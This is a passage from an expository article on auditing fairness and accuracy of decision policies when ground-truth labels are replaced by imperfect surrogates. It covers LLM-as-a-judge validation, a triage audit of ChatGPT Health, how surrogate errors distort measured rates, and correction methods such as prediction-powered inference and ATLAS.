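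An earlier version of *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (2025) compared five models on a public dataset of online comments whose raters had been forced to pick one answer. Claude Sonnet 3.5 agreed best with those answers. But if 30% of the raters who answered "not toxic" or "hard to say" would also have accepted "toxic", Claude's decisions about which comments to allow would match the human standard only 55% of the time, compared with 84% for Mistral Small. Nobody had measured that 30%, so the result shows how much the choice of model can depend on information the dataset lacks. The final version covers 11 rating tasks and nine commercial models. It found that tests based on forced answers could select a judge that performed up to 31% worse than the one selected using response sets, which include every answer a rater considers acceptable.

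A yes-or-no question with an added "both are reasonable" option collects the same information as a response set. In simulations by Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, one rating per case with this option was as useful for choosing a judge as three ratings per case without it.

Response sets can conceal unfairness, however, if an auditor counts every defensible decision as correct. Suppose a moderation policy removes all the borderline comments from one group and none from another. Every decision is defensible, so the policy's error rate is zero for both groups. The auditor should therefore also compare how often the policy decides against each group in the disputed cases.

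### A 2026 audit of ChatGPT Health

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a health advice feature for the public, in January 2026. Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026), in *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, tested its advice on how urgently people should seek care. They wrote two versions of each of 30 medical scenarios, one with only symptoms and history and one with added findings such as laboratory results. Three physicians independently chose the correct advice for these 60 cases on a four-level scale, with high agreement (kappa 0.90). They gave half of the cases a single correct level and the other half two acceptable levels.

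The researchers then presented each case in 16 variations, changing the patient's race and sex, whether the patient faced obstacles to getting care, and whether the message included a comment such as a friend's reassurance. This produced 960 responses. The table shows the cases with one correct level.

| Correct advice | Cases | Responses | Responses that matched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor at home | 8 | 128 | 35% |
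| See a doctor within weeks | 8 | 128 | 93% |
| See a doctor within 24–48 hours | 10 | 160 | 77% |
| Go to the emergency department | 4 | 64 | 48% |

ChatGPT Health gave advice that was not urgent enough in 52% of responses to emergencies. When two urgency levels were acceptable, 96% of its answers gave one of them, but 61% chose the less urgent one. The comparison by race was inconclusive. The advice was not urgent enough for 17.0% of Black patients and 14.3% of white patients, but the data were compatible with anything from an 8-point advantage to a 14-point disadvantage for Black patients.

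The 52% figure depends heavily on a few labels. It comes from four cases covering two conditions, an asthma attack and a dangerous complication of diabetes, and asthma accounts for 28 of the 33 responses that were not urgent enough. Ramaswamy and colleagues write that no experienced clinician would delay treatment for these patients. But the physician Fraile Navarro and colleagues consulted, one of their co-authors, did not think the emergency department was the only acceptable answer for the asthma cases. If seeing a doctor within 24–48 hours were also acceptable for those cases, only the diabetes cases would remain as emergencies, with 5 failures in 32 responses, or 16%.

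One physician's opinion does not prove the original labels wrong, but it shows why the kappa of 0.90 is only limited reassurance. All three labelling physicians had co-written the study, and one had compiled the medical guidelines they all used, so their judgements were less independent than one might assume from the kappa.

Fraile Navarro and colleagues also tested how much the format mattered, using six other models and one version of each of the 60 cases. On the four emergencies, the models' advice was not urgent enough in 17% of responses to the original prompt. This rose to 50% when the researchers rewrote the cases as ordinary patient messages and let the models answer freely. It was 21% when the models had to answer the same messages with a single letter.

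Two language models acted as judges and assigned each free answer to one of the four levels. Many answers included advice to see a doctor that day and to go to the emergency department if a test result was high or symptoms returned, but the judges had to choose a single level. The models being tested wrote a new answer for each format, so differences between formats could come from the advice, the scoring, or both.

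The researchers then asked a physician to check 15 difficult answers. The physician always agreed with at least one of the two judges about what the answer recommended, but the physician's own opinion of the right advice was within the official range for only six of the 15. Most of the remaining disagreement was therefore about the medical standard, and better judges would not have resolved it.

Counting acceptable alternatives as correct can also change the result. In *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* (2026), ChatGPT-5.5 matched the preferred triage level in 77.3% of responses about respiratory problems. The figure rose to 88.7% when the researchers also counted other answers they had listed in advance as acceptable.

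### Conformity to a standard

Chew and Williams define the true label in a subjective task as the one the adjudication procedure would assign, and they note that treating that label as an objective fact requires a further assumption. An audit based on such labels measures how often a policy departs from a standard of judgement, but not whether following that standard leads to good outcomes.

This limit is clear in an audit of prior authorization, in which an American health insurer decides whether to cover a treatment before the patient receives it. *Anterior's Approach to Fairness Evaluation of Automated Prior Authorization System* (Selvaraj, Mahmoud and Iravane, 2026) reports the researchers' evaluation of their own company's software, which uses language models to recommend approving a request or passing it to a person. They compared its recommendations with nurses' decisions in 7,166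 cases and counted any difference as an error. The error rate was 5.8% for women and 6.3% for men. The researchers found no meaningful gaps by sex, age or socioeconomic status, but they had usable race data for only 920 cases and called the comparison by race inconclusive.

Selvaraj and colleagues had decided in advance to treat gaps of up to five percentage points between groups as unimportant. The average error rate was about 6%, so one group could have an error rate of 8% and another 4% without exceeding that margin. The error rate also combines wrongly approved requests with unnecessary referrals, although only unnecessary referrals delay a patient's care. The nurses made their decisions after the software had made its recommendation, but the paper does not report whether they could see it. If they could, some of the agreement may come from nurses following the software.

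Even a perfectly blinded version of this audit would test only whether the software applies the insurer's guidelines as a nurse would. Suppose a guideline requires six months of physiotherapy before a scan, and people in rural areas have trouble finding a physiotherapist. The nurses and the software could agree on every request from those areas, so the audit would record no errors even if many patients went without a scan they needed.

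## How errors in the surrogate change the audit's results

Some surrogate labels will be wrong, however the auditor obtains them. Which labels are wrong often affects the audit's results more than how many are wrong. A surrogate that is right for 90% of people can still make an even-handed policy look biased or a poor policy look excellent.

### The mixing formula

With surrogate labels, the auditor calculates the true positive rate among the cases that the surrogate labels positive. Some of those cases are truly positive, and the policy marks them positive at its true positive rate (TPR). The rest are truly negative, and the policy marks them positive at its false positive rate (FPR). The measured rate is a weighted average of the two:

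Measured TPR = q × TPR + (1 − q) × FPR

Here q is the surrogate's precision, the share of its positive labels that are correct. It depends on the base rate b:

q = b × sensitivity / [b × sensitivity + (1 − b) × (1 − specificity)]

If r is the share of the surrogate's negative labels that are correct, then similarly:

Measured FPR = r × FPR + (1 − r) × TPR

*Classification with Asymmetric Label Noise* (Blanchard, Flaska and colleagues, 2013) gives equivalent equations. These equations hold only if the surrogate's errors are unrelated to the policy's decision among cases with the same ideal label. Below, we call such errors independent.

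Subtracting the second equation from the first gives:

Measured TPR − measured FPR = (q + r − 1) × (TPR − FPR)

If a surrogate is imperfect but better than guessing, q + r − 1 is between 0 and 1, so independent errors make the policy look worse at telling positive cases from negative ones. Such errors cannot make a useless policy look skilful, so the random policy's good score in the uplift example must have come from labels that depended on the treatment.

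False positives and misses in the surrogate affect the audit's results differently. If the surrogate has no false positives, q is 1 and the measured true positive rate is correct, however many positive cases the surrogate misses. *A Meta-Analysis of Typhoid Diagnostic Accuracy Studies* gives an example in which 20% of patients are infected and the reference test misses half of the infections but has no false positives. A second test, which detects 80% of infections and wrongly flags 10% of healthy patients, has a measured true positive rate of 80%. Its measured false positive rate is 17.8% instead of 10%, because some of the patients it seems to flag wrongly have infections that the reference test missed.

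### A false gap from unequal base rates

Suppose a policy has a true positive rate of 80% and a false positive rate of 20% in each of two groups of 1,000 people. The surrogate has 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity in both groups. The groups differ only in their base rates.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Truly positive | 500 | 100 |
| Truly positive and labelled positive | 450 | 90 |
| Truly negative but labelled positive | 50 | 90 |
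| Surrogate's precision, q | 450/500 = 90% | 90/180 = 50% |
| Labelled positive and marked positive by the policy | 360 + 10 = 370 | 72 + 18 = 90 |
| Measured true positive rate | 370/500 = 74% | 90/180 = 50% |

The measured gap in equal opportunity is 24 percentage points, although the policy treats the groups identically and the surrogate is equally accurate in both. In group B, the surrogate wrongly labels 10% of the 900 truly negative people as positive, so half of its positive labels are false. The measured false positive rates also differ, at 26% in group A and 21% in group B.

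*Challenges in the real world use of classification accuracy metrics* (Foody and Huang, 2023) works through an example with the same numbers as group B. The true positive rate is independent of the base rate only when the labels are perfect, although researchers often recommend it for that independence.

A policy that makes no mistakes would have a measured true positive rate equal to q. *Impact of Label Noise from Large Language Models Generated Annotations* (2025) simulated a perfect diagnostic model and scored it against imperfect labels from a language model. When 30% of patients had the disease, the measured true positive rate was between 79.4% and 100%, depending on how accurate the labels were. When 10% had it, even a small loss of specificity in the labels sharply lowered the measured true positive rate, while the measured false positive rate stayed below 2%. When 90% had it, the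 measured false positive rate was instead the more sensitive to label errors.

A surrogate's precision does not carry over from one population to another. *Prevalence Determines Precision* (2026) measured this effect in a deployed dataset where the true labels could be recovered. It also found that the accuracy of the labelling rules changed between pools of data, although many methods for correcting such labels assume it stays constant.

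Label errors may affect audit results more for small groups. Adebayo, Hall and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying and mitigating the impact of label errors on model disparity metrics*, randomly flipped up to 30% of the labels used to test fixed models and measured the change in calibration error, the mismatch between predicted probabilities and observed rates. The percentage change was larger for the smallest group than for the largest in every dataset. In one income prediction task, flipping 10% of labels changed the calibration error by at least 20%. The mixing formula does not include group size, so for error rates some of this sensitivity may come from unequal base rates or from chance, which affects small groups more.

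### Mistakes that the surrogate and the policy share

Surrogate errors that are independent of the policy's errors usually make the policy look worse than it is. Errors that the two share can make it look much better, because the audit counts a wrong decision as correct whenever the surrogate label is wrong in the same way.

In an example audit of 1,000 cases, 200 are truly positive. The policy has a true positive rate of 70% and a false positive rate of 20%, so it marks 140 of the positive cases and 160 of the negative ones as positive. The surrogate has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90%, so it correctly labels 160 cases positive and wrongly labels another 80 positive.

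| | Independent errors | Errors overlap as far as possible |
|---|---|---|
| Truly positive, and both say positive | 112 | 140 |
| Truly negative, and both say positive | 16 | 80 |
| Measured true positive rate (really 70%) | 128/240 = 53% | 220/240 = 92% |
| Measured false positive rate (really 20%) | 172/760 = 23% | 80/760 = 11% |

The surrogate is right in 880 of the 1,000 cases in both columns. If the two sets of mistakes overlapped as little as possible, the measured true positive rate would be 100/240, or 42%. For the same policy and the same surrogate accuracy, the measured rate can be anywhere from 42% to 92%, so the surrogate's accuracy alone is not enough to determine whether an audit is sound.

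Most of the inflation comes from false alarms that the policy and the surrogate share. Compared with independent errors, full overlap adds 64 truly negative cases and 28 truly positive ones to the policy's apparent successes. This is typical when positive cases are rare, because there are many more negative cases for both to get wrong.

Even a policy with no skill can score well if its errors overlap with the surrogate's. Foody and Huang simulated a classifier no better than a coin toss and a reference that was wrong 30% of the time, with as much overlap between their errors as possible. If half of all cases were positive, the classifier's measured true positive rate would be 80% and its measured false positive rate 20%.

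Even partial overlap matters. In the typhoid example, a correlation of 0.4 between the two tests' results among infected patients raises the measured true positive rate from 80% to 96%.

Large overlaps sometimes produce impossible results. In the table's right-hand column, the measured rates differ by 81 percentage points. With q = 0.67 and r = 0.95, the mixing formula gives a real difference of 132 points, but the maximum possible is 100. An auditor who gets such a result knows that the errors are not independent or that the estimates of q and r are wrong. With smaller overlaps, the result stays within the possible range, so it doesn't reveal the problem.

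*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured this kind of overlap by using one language model at a time to judge the answers of others, then comparing its verdicts with the correct answers. Each judge overstated the accuracy of models weaker than itself, because it accepted wrong answers that it would also have given. The effect was especially strong for models from the judge's own provider or family.

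Adding more judges helps less when the judges tend to make the same errors. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten language-model judges. By the standard formula for correlated measurements, the average of ten such judges is about as precise as the average of 3.5 independent ones. The correlation was stronger among the most accurate frontier models, even when they came from different companies. In up to 28% of comparisons, one system seemed significantly better than another until the researchers accounted for shared errors.

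### Errors that differ between groups

Surrogate error is differential if, among cases with the same ideal label, its rate differs between groups or varies with the policy's decision. When the rate differs between groups, an audit can show a performance gap that does not exist. *The path toward equal performance in medical machine learning* (Petersen, Holm and colleagues, 2023) cites chest X-ray datasets in which the oldest patients' labels contained the most errors. Judged against such labels, a model that is equally good for young and old patients would look worse for the old ones.

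Differential error can also hide a real gap. Suppose a hospital offers support to 80% of high-need patients in group A, 60% of high-need patients in group B, and 20% of the other patients in each group. The auditor uses high cost as the surrogate for need, but some group A patients with generous insurance have high costs without being very ill.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with high need | 200 of 1,000 | 200 of 1,000 |
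| High need and high cost | 160 | 160 |
| High cost without high need | 80 | 0 |
| High cost and offered support | 128 + 16 = 144 | 96 + 0 = 96 |
| Measured true positive rate | 144/240 = 60% | 96/160 = 60% |

Errors in group A's labels make the policy look worse there than it is, which lowers that group's result to group B's and hides the 20-point gap. Checking group B's labels more carefully would not reveal the gap, because those labels are already right for 96% of patients, compared with 88% in group A.

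The errors in re-arrest data probably differ between groups for some offences, such as drug crimes, and not for others. Fogliato, G'Sell and Chouldechova (2020), in *Fairness Evaluation in Presence of Biased Noisy Labels*, cite limited evidence that uneven policing is not a major factor in arrests for violent crime. An auditor might therefore trust a comparison of groups based on violent re-arrests more than one based on all re-arrests.

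Fogliato and colleagues also show how offenders who escape arrest affect the result. Suppose a risk score flags 60 of 100 people who are re-arrested, but only 15 of 50 who reoffend without being caught. The measured true positive rate is 60%, but the real rate is 75/150, or 50%. The measured rate is too high whenever the score flags uncaught offenders less often than caught ones, which the researchers think is more likely than the reverse. If most of the uncaught offenders belong to one group, the score's failures in that group will be the hardest to detect.

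An auditor should also not assume that error rates measured in one group apply to another. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) studies the equivalent mistake in comparing AI models, which is to adjust two models' scores using a single set of error rates for the judge. If the judge is less reliable for one model than for the other, the adjusted comparison can favour the wrong model with high apparent confidence, as it did in a test on real exam questions.

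### Turning a noisy score into a label

Many surrogates start as a score, such as a predicted level of need, and the auditor labels everyone above a cutoff as positive. Random noise in the score still produces non-random errors in the labels, because people near the cutoff are the most likely to be mislabeled. *A toolkit for measurement error correction, with a focus on nutritional epidemiology* explains that dividing a noisy measurement into categories can therefore make the classification errors depend on the outcome under study.

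In an audit, the outcome under study is the policy's decision. Suppose patients have high need if their true score is above 7, and the auditor's measurement is equally likely to be one point too high or one point too low.

| True need | Patients | Offered support | Labelled high need |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 100 | 90 | 100 |
| 7.5 | 100 | 50 | 50 |
| 6.5 | 100 | 40 | 50 |
| 3 | 100 | 10 | 0 |

The policy's true positive rate is 140/200, or 70%, and its false positive rate is 50/200, or 25%. The surrogate labels 200 patients as high need, and 150 of them are, so q is 75%. The mixing formula then predicts a measured true positive rate of 59%. The audit would instead measure (90 + 25 + 20)/200, or 67.5%, because the policy and the surrogate both tend to misclassify borderline patients.

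This result of 67.5% happens to be close to the real 70%, because the shared errors offset most of the dilution. But an auditor who assumed independent errors and corrected the result with the mixing formula would get 87.5%, which is much further from the truth. That figure is plausible, so the auditor would have no reason to doubt it.

*A Simulation Study of Categorizing Continuous Exposure Variables Measured with Error* found noticeable differential error when the cutoff was at an extreme of the distribution. Auditors often need such cutoffs for programmes with few places. One hospital, for example, automatically identified only the top 3% of patients.

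### Why more data does not help

Labelling more cases reduces random variation but does not correct errors in the labels. In the example with unequal base rates, group B had a measured true positive rate of 50% and a real one of 80%. With 180 positive labels, the 95% confidence interval would extend about seven percentage points either side of 50%. With 18,000, it would extend less than one point. Both intervals exclude the real rate, but the narrower one makes the measured rate look far more convincing.

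How often a confidence interval misses the truth depends on the size of the bias relative to the standard error, which measures random variation in the estimate. If the two are equal, a 95% interval contains the truth about 83% of the time. Quadrupling the sample halves the standard error but leaves the bias unchanged, so the figure falls to 48%. Quadrupling it again reduces the figure to 2%. A bias that hardly matters in a pilot can therefore be the main source of error in an audit of a million cases, a size that language models have made affordable.

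### Remote jobs that the label missed

*Who Is the Regression About?* (Farahat, November 2026) shows how a label can pass the usual check and still give a badly wrong result. Farahat used a 7-billion-parameter language model to label 35,618 LinkedIn job postings as fully remote or not, based on their titles and descriptions. A regression then compared the pay of remote and other jobs with similar industries, experience levels and work types.

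The difference between a policy's measured true and false positive rates is the coefficient from a regression of its decisions on the surrogate label. Farahat's study used a closely related regression, with salary in place of the decision, though it was not an audit of a decision policy.

About 95% of the postings labeled remote were in fact remote, judging by their text. Yet the label's errors made the regression coefficient nearly 40% too low. The coefficient was 0.086, which means that remote jobs paid about 9% more. After Farahat corrected the errors using 650 carefully read postings, it rose to about 0.14, or 15% more pay.

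Farahat treated the employers' own remote-work field as the correct answer and removed one kind of error at a time to find out which errors were responsible.

| Label used in the regression | Coefficient |
|---|---|
| Employer's field | 0.150 |
| Language model's label | 0.086 |
| Same label without its false positives | 0.077 |
| Same label without its misses | 0.153 |
| Same number of misses, chosen at random | 0.128 |

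The whole bias comes from remote postings that the language model failed to label as remote. It missed 2,637 of the 4,787 postings that employers had marked as remote, or 55%. A precision check cannot detect these misses, because it covers only the postings that the model labelled remote.

The bias also depended on which jobs the model missed. It usually recognised short postings that announced remote work at the top, but often missed long ones that mentioned it once further down. Long postings tended to be for better-paid jobs, and among otherwise similar remote jobs, the missed ones paid about 8% more than the ones the model found. Each miss therefore distorted both sides of the comparison by moving a well-paid job from the remote group to the other group. When Farahat kept the number of misses the same but chose them at random, about two thirds of the bias disappeared.

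The evidence for the bias comes mainly from the employers' field, which covers every posting. The corrected estimate is much less precise, with a 95% confidence interval from roughly 0.08 to 0.19 that includes the uncorrected 0.086. The employers' field has errors too. Of the postings that the model seemed to have wrongly labelled remote, 86% were remote according to their text. About half of the remote postings that the model missed did not mention working arrangements, so even a better model could not have labelled them correctly from the description alone.

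False positives can sometimes do more damage than misses. Farahat calculates that if 3% of cases are truly positive and errors are random, false positives do more damage unless misses outnumber them by about 33 to 1. This matches the mixing formula, in which a few false positives can greatly reduce precision when positive cases are rare. But if the label misses half of the positive cases, and the missed cases differ from the ones it finds by half the size of the true gap, misses do more damage once they outnumber false positives by about 1.4 to 1. The auditor cannot tell which situation applies without examining some of the cases the surrogate labelled negative.

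### Recognising each type of error

The symptoms below are reasons for suspicion, not proof, and an audit can be badly distorted without showing any of them.

| Error in the surrogate | Direction of distortion | Possible symptom |
|---|---|---|
| Independent false positives | Measured true positive rate moves towards the false positive rate, especially where the base rate is low | Groups with few positive labels have the lowest measured true positive rates |
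| Independent misses, with no false positives | Measured false positive rate is too high, especially where the base rate is high; the true positive rate is unaffected | Groups with many positive labels have the highest measured false positive rates |
| Mistakes shared with the policy | Policy looks better than it would with independent errors, and often better than it is | Results get much worse with a surrogate from a different source, or correcting for independent errors gives an impossible rate |
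| Error rates that differ between groups | A gap can appear, disappear or reverse | The gap changes when the auditor switches surrogates |
| A cutoff applied to a noisy score | Either direction, because dilution and shared errors pull against each other | Results change when the cutoff moves slightly |
| Misses related to the policy's decision | True positive rate is too high if the policy also tends to overlook the missed cases, and too low if it tends to find them | Precision is high, but the missed cases differ from the ones the surrogate finds |

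## Correcting the results with a small sample of trusted labels

An auditor who can measure the surrogate's errors can remove much of the distortion they cause. Measuring them usually requires a trusted sample, a small random sample of cases labelled by the best standard available. For example, an auditor might use healthcare cost to label 10,000 patients as high or low need, then ask doctors to read the full records of 200 of them, chosen at random, and judge each patient's need.

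The correction depends on the trusted labels being right. If the doctors also overlook illnesses that nobody has treated, the correction will leave that error in place. *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference* (2023) lists this among the limits of its correction method, and notes that even the test sets for machine learning competitions contain wrong labels.

For some ideal labels, no trusted sample can exist. Whether a person would benefit from an offer depends on what would happen with and without it, and no expert can observe both. Even assigning the offer by lottery gives only average effects and a range for the share of people who would respond only if they received it. An auditor can learn more when the label depends on just one potential outcome, such as whether an applicant would repay a loan if approved, because a lender can approve some refused applicants at random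 and see who repays.

### Two ways to correct a rate

The simplest quantity to correct is θ, the share of cases that are truly positive. If the auditor knows the surrogate's sensitivity (Se) and specificity (Sp), the Rogan–Gladen estimator calculates θ from p, the share of cases that the surrogate labels positive. It is the same formula that converted high cost into high need earlier:

θ = (p + Sp − 1) / (Se + Sp − 1)

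If the surrogate labels 30% of cases positive and both accuracies are 90%, the estimate is 0.20/0.80 = 25%.

The second method, from *Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023), does not need the two error rates. It subtracts the surrogate's average error in the trusted sample:

θ = p − (surrogate's positive share in the sample − trusted positive share in the sample)

Suppose the surrogate marks 30% of all cases as positive. Within the sample, it marks 28% as positive and the experts mark 22%, so the corrected estimate of the positive rate is 30 − (28 − 22) = 24%.

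Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, compared the two methods for language models that judge other models' answers. With N cases that have only a surrogate label and n trusted ones, the variances are:

Prediction-powered: p(1 − p)/N + [θ(1 − Se) + (1 − θ)(1 − Sp) − (θ − p)²]/n

Rogan–Gladen: {p(1 − p)/N + [θSe(1 − Se) + (1 − θ)Sp(1 − Sp)]/n} / (Se + Sp − 1)²

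Adding cheap surrogate labels shrinks the first term in each formula, but only more trusted labels shrink the second. The Rogan–Gladen formula also divides by (Se + Sp − 1)², which is tiny for a weak surrogate and so makes the variance large. Chen and colleagues prove that in large samples, the Rogan–Gladen variance is always larger than the other method's unless the surrogate is perfect.

Prediction-powered inference can still be worse than ignoring the surrogate. A tuned version called PPI++ avoids this by giving the surrogate a weight λ:

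θ = trusted share in the sample + λ × (surrogate share overall − surrogate share in the sample)

A weight of 1 gives the ordinary version, and a weight of 0 uses the trusted labels alone. For binary labels, the best weight is close to q + r − 1, where q and r are the shares of the surrogate's positive and negative labels that are correct. In the example with 90% accuracy, the best weight is about 0.7, so the estimate becomes 22 + 0.7 × 2 = 23.4%.

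The table shows the 95% margin of error in percentage points, calculated with the formulas for 10,000 surrogate labels and 200 trusted ones when 25% of cases are truly positive.

| Method | Surrogate 90% accurate | Surrogate 70% accurate |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted labels only | ±6.0 | ±6.0 |
| Rogan–Gladen | ±5.3 | ±16.1 |
| Prediction-powered | ±4.4 | ±7.4 |
| PPI++ | ±4.0 | ±5.6 |

Chen and colleagues also tested the methods on people's choices between pairs of chatbot answers. They kept the human verdicts for a tenth of the 414 to 494 comparisons in each set and used GPT-4o-mini or GPT-5.2 to judge the rest. In some cases, intervals based on the models' uncorrected verdicts never contained the true win rate. The 90% intervals from PPI++ contained it close to 90% of the time and were 0.27 to 0.30 wide, compared with 0.76 to 0.96 for Rogan–Gladen. But by the standard formula, the 41 to 49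 human verdicts alone would have given intervals about 0.24 to 0.26 wide, so the model judges were apparently too weak to help.

Rogan–Gladen has the advantage that its error rates can come from another study if the surrogate makes errors at the same rates in both places. The average error used in prediction-powered inference can't be reused this way because it also depends on the share of cases that are positive. A surrogate with 90% sensitivity and specificity overstates the positive share by five points where 25% of cases are positive, but understates it by two points where 60% are. An auditor comparing two groups with prediction-powered inference therefore needs a trusted sample from each, even if the surrogate is equally accurate in both.

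### A true positive rate for each group

Surrogate errors affect both the numerator and the denominator of a true positive rate, so the auditor corrects each separately and then divides.

In the earlier example with unequal base rates, one group of 1,000 people had a true positive rate of 80%, but the surrogate labels gave 50%. The table shows the correction using a trusted sample of 200 whose proportions happen to match the group's exactly.

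| | Surrogate, whole group | Surrogate, sample | Trusted, sample | Corrected share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive, and marked positive by the policy | 9% | 18 of 200 = 9% | 16 of 200 = 8% | 8% |
| Positive | 18% | 36 of 200 = 18% | 20 of 200 = 10% | 10% |
| True positive rate | 50% | 50% | 80% | 80% |

Real samples are noisier, and here the trusted estimate rests on only 20 truly positive people.

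In *Reliable fairness auditing with semi-supervised inference*, Gao and Gronsbell (2025) get more from such samples by fitting a model within each group that predicts the trusted label from the policy's score, its decision and any other useful recorded information. They apply the model to everyone without a trusted label, add up the predicted probabilities for people the policy marked positive, and divide by the sum for the whole group.

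The two sums can be accurate even if the model's individual predictions are poor. Because the model's inputs include the policy's decision, fitting it makes its average error in the labelled sample almost zero, both among people the policy marked positive and among the rest. In audits of health records and medical images, the method reduced variance by about 50% compared with using trusted labels alone, which is roughly equivalent to doubling the trusted sample. This saves substantial time when a medical image can take 2 to 15 minutes to label.

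An auditor can also adjust the whole ratio at once. *Generalized Prediction-Powered Inference, with Application to Binary Classifier Evaluation* (Zou, Witten and Williamson, 2026) starts with the true positive rate from the trusted sample, then adds a weighted difference between the surrogate-based rates in the full data and in the sample. With the best weight, the variance in large samples is never higher than with trusted labels alone. The paper also adapts the method to trusted samples whose mix of cases differs from the rest of the data. The auditor must then decide which population the rate should describe, because a policy can have different true positive rates in different populations, such as hospital patients and the general public.

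### Checking some cases more often than others

A simple random sample wastes effort when positive cases are rare. Design-based supervised learning, the method in *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference*, lets the auditor check some kinds of case more often and then corrects for having done so. Each case gets the value

prediction + (R/π) × (trusted label − prediction)

where R is 1 if an expert checked the case and 0 if not, and π is the chance that the auditor would select it for checking. If the chance was one in 30, each error found represents 30 errors in the full data.

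In the full method, a model fitted on other cases makes the prediction, but the surrogate label itself will do for an example. A surrogate labels 1,000 of 10,000 job applicants as qualified, and the auditor checks applicants at different rates:

| Surrogate label | Applicants | Checked | Errors found | Estimated errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qualified | 1,000 | 200 (one in 5) | 40 | 40 × 5 = 200 |
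| Not qualified | 9,000 | 300 (one in 30) | 6 | 6 × 30 = 180 |

The corrected number of qualified applicants is 1,000 − 200 + 180 = 980. If the auditor treated the 500 checked cases as a simple random sample, the result would be only 320. The surrogate labels 40% of those cases qualified and the experts label 33.2% qualified, so the auditor would subtract the 6.8-point difference from the surrogate's overall rate of 10% and get 3.2%.

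The auditor must therefore know the selection probabilities. If a manager picks cases that "look doubtful" without recording how, nobody can tell how many unchecked errors each discovered error represents. Every kind of case also needs some chance of selection. An auditor who checked only applicants labelled qualified would find none of the 180 qualified applicants who were labelled unqualified.

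The method makes no assumption about how the surrogate errs, and a poor surrogate only makes the estimate less precise. In tests on 18 text-labelling tasks with language models, its estimates had low bias and its intervals had approximately correct coverage. However, its values are not labels for individuals, since an applicant whom the surrogate missed and an expert found gets a value of 30.

### How many trusted labels are enough

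Corrections protect an audit from false gaps, but a small trusted sample can easily miss a real one. Chen, Guo and Li (2026), in *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference*, show how to calculate the required sample in advance. For an 80% chance of detecting a gap of Δ between two groups at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs about

n = 7.85 × [v_A(1 − R²_A) + v_B(1 − R²_B)] / Δ²

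trusted labels, as long as surrogate labels are plentiful. Here v is the group's rate multiplied by one minus that rate, and R² is the squared correlation between the surrogate and trusted measures of the outcome. As a rule of thumb, an R² of 0.5 halves the number of trusted labels.

Suppose the outcome is whether the policy's decision was wrong. The surrogate measure counts a decision as wrong if it differs from the surrogate label. The table gives the number of trusted labels needed in each group when the surrogate's sensitivity and specificity are equal and its errors are independent of the policy's decisions.

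| Surrogate accuracy | Error rates of 20% and 30% | Error rates of 20% and 25% |
|---|---|---|
| No surrogate | 291 | 1,091 |
| 70% | 255 | 963 |
| 80% | 205 | 784 |
| 90% | 125 | 488 |

Halving the gap roughly quadruples the number of trusted labels needed, and a surrogate with 70% accuracy reduces that number by only about an eighth. If the surrogate shares many of the policy's mistakes, R² will usually be lower and the auditor will need more labels than the table shows. A small pilot sample is the safest way to estimate R².

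Comparing true positive rates takes more labels, because only truly positive cases count. Without a surrogate, detecting a difference between 80% and 70% requires 291 truly positive cases per group. If 10% of people are positive, that means labeling about 2,900 randomly chosen cases per group. Checking a larger share of the cases with a positive surrogate label, and weighting the results as described above, would reduce that number.

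Surrogates also reduce the number of trusted labels needed by less when the outcome is rare. A surrogate with 90% sensitivity and specificity cuts the labels needed to estimate the share of positive cases by about 57% when 25% of cases are positive, but by only 12% when 2% are. Chen and colleagues found a similarly small reduction with skin images, 1.8% of which showed melanoma. Their best image model reduced the number of confirmed diagnoses needed only from 1,334 to 1,296.

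Having too few unlabelled cases can also limit how many labels a model saves. In a study of pancreas cells, a model with an R² of 0.98 reduced the required labels from 785 to 306. This reduction was much smaller than the rule of thumb suggests because the plan allowed for only 500 unlabelled cells.

### Targeted checks and early stopping

An auditor with a fixed budget can put more labels where the remaining uncertainty is greatest. *Allocating Human Oversight in AI-Enabled Analytics* (Ye, Lyu and Tao, 2026) uses a classical rule that makes the number of labels in each segment proportional to √(importance × remaining variance / cost per label). The remaining variance is the variance that the surrogate cannot explain. If it is 0.16 in one group and 0.04 in another, and the groups are equally important and equally expensive to label, the first should get twice as many labels.

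The auditor does not know these variances at the start, so the method estimates them as labels arrive. On a real survey with 68 questions, it matched the accuracy of an equal split with up to 4.5% fewer human answers. The saving reached 22.7% in a simulation where the questions differed more.

In *Not All Mislabels Are Equal*, Lin, Krever and colleagues (2026) also consider which errors would change the result most. They studied wildlife records from Kenya of the kind used to calculate conservation payments. Mistaking cattle for a lion adds a rare species and can inflate the payment, while confusing two common, similar species hardly changes it. Across 33,403 records, the diversity score was 8.16 with the original labels and 4.94 with the experts' labels.

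ATLAS divides the records into strata by label and camera location and predicts how the experts would correct the records in each one. It selects records for checking more often from large strata whose effect on the score is uncertain, but gives every unchecked record some chance of selection. It then uses each record's selection probability to weight its result, so a bad prediction slows the audit but doesn't bias it.

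ATLAS also lets the auditor stop labeling as soon as the result is precise enough. An ordinary 95% confidence interval is reliable for one planned look at the data. If an auditor checks it after every label and stops when a gap appears, false alarms become much more common. ATLAS instead produces a confidence sequence, a series of intervals that, with at least the stated probability, all contain the true value.

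The method builds its intervals using imaginary bets. For every possible value of the score, it places one series of bets that the true score is higher and another that it is lower, each starting with $1. If the value is correct, the bets are fair, and each series has at most a one in 40 chance of ever reaching $40. The method discards a value when either series reaches $40, so the chance of ever discarding the correct value is at most 5%, however often the auditor checks the results.

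To estimate the share of wrong labels within two percentage points, ATLAS typically needed 603 expert checks, while an earlier method that also allowed early stopping needed 4,021. ATLAS needed only 814 checks when it chose records at random, so targeting accounted for only a small part of that saving. Targeting helped more with complicated scores such as diversity, reducing the number of checks by 36% to 71%.

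Lin and colleagues extend the intervals to recall (the true positive rate). A fairness auditor could run the method in each group, treating the policy's decisions as the labels to check. The guarantee covers only the records in the dataset and depends on the experts being right.

### When trusted labels contain errors

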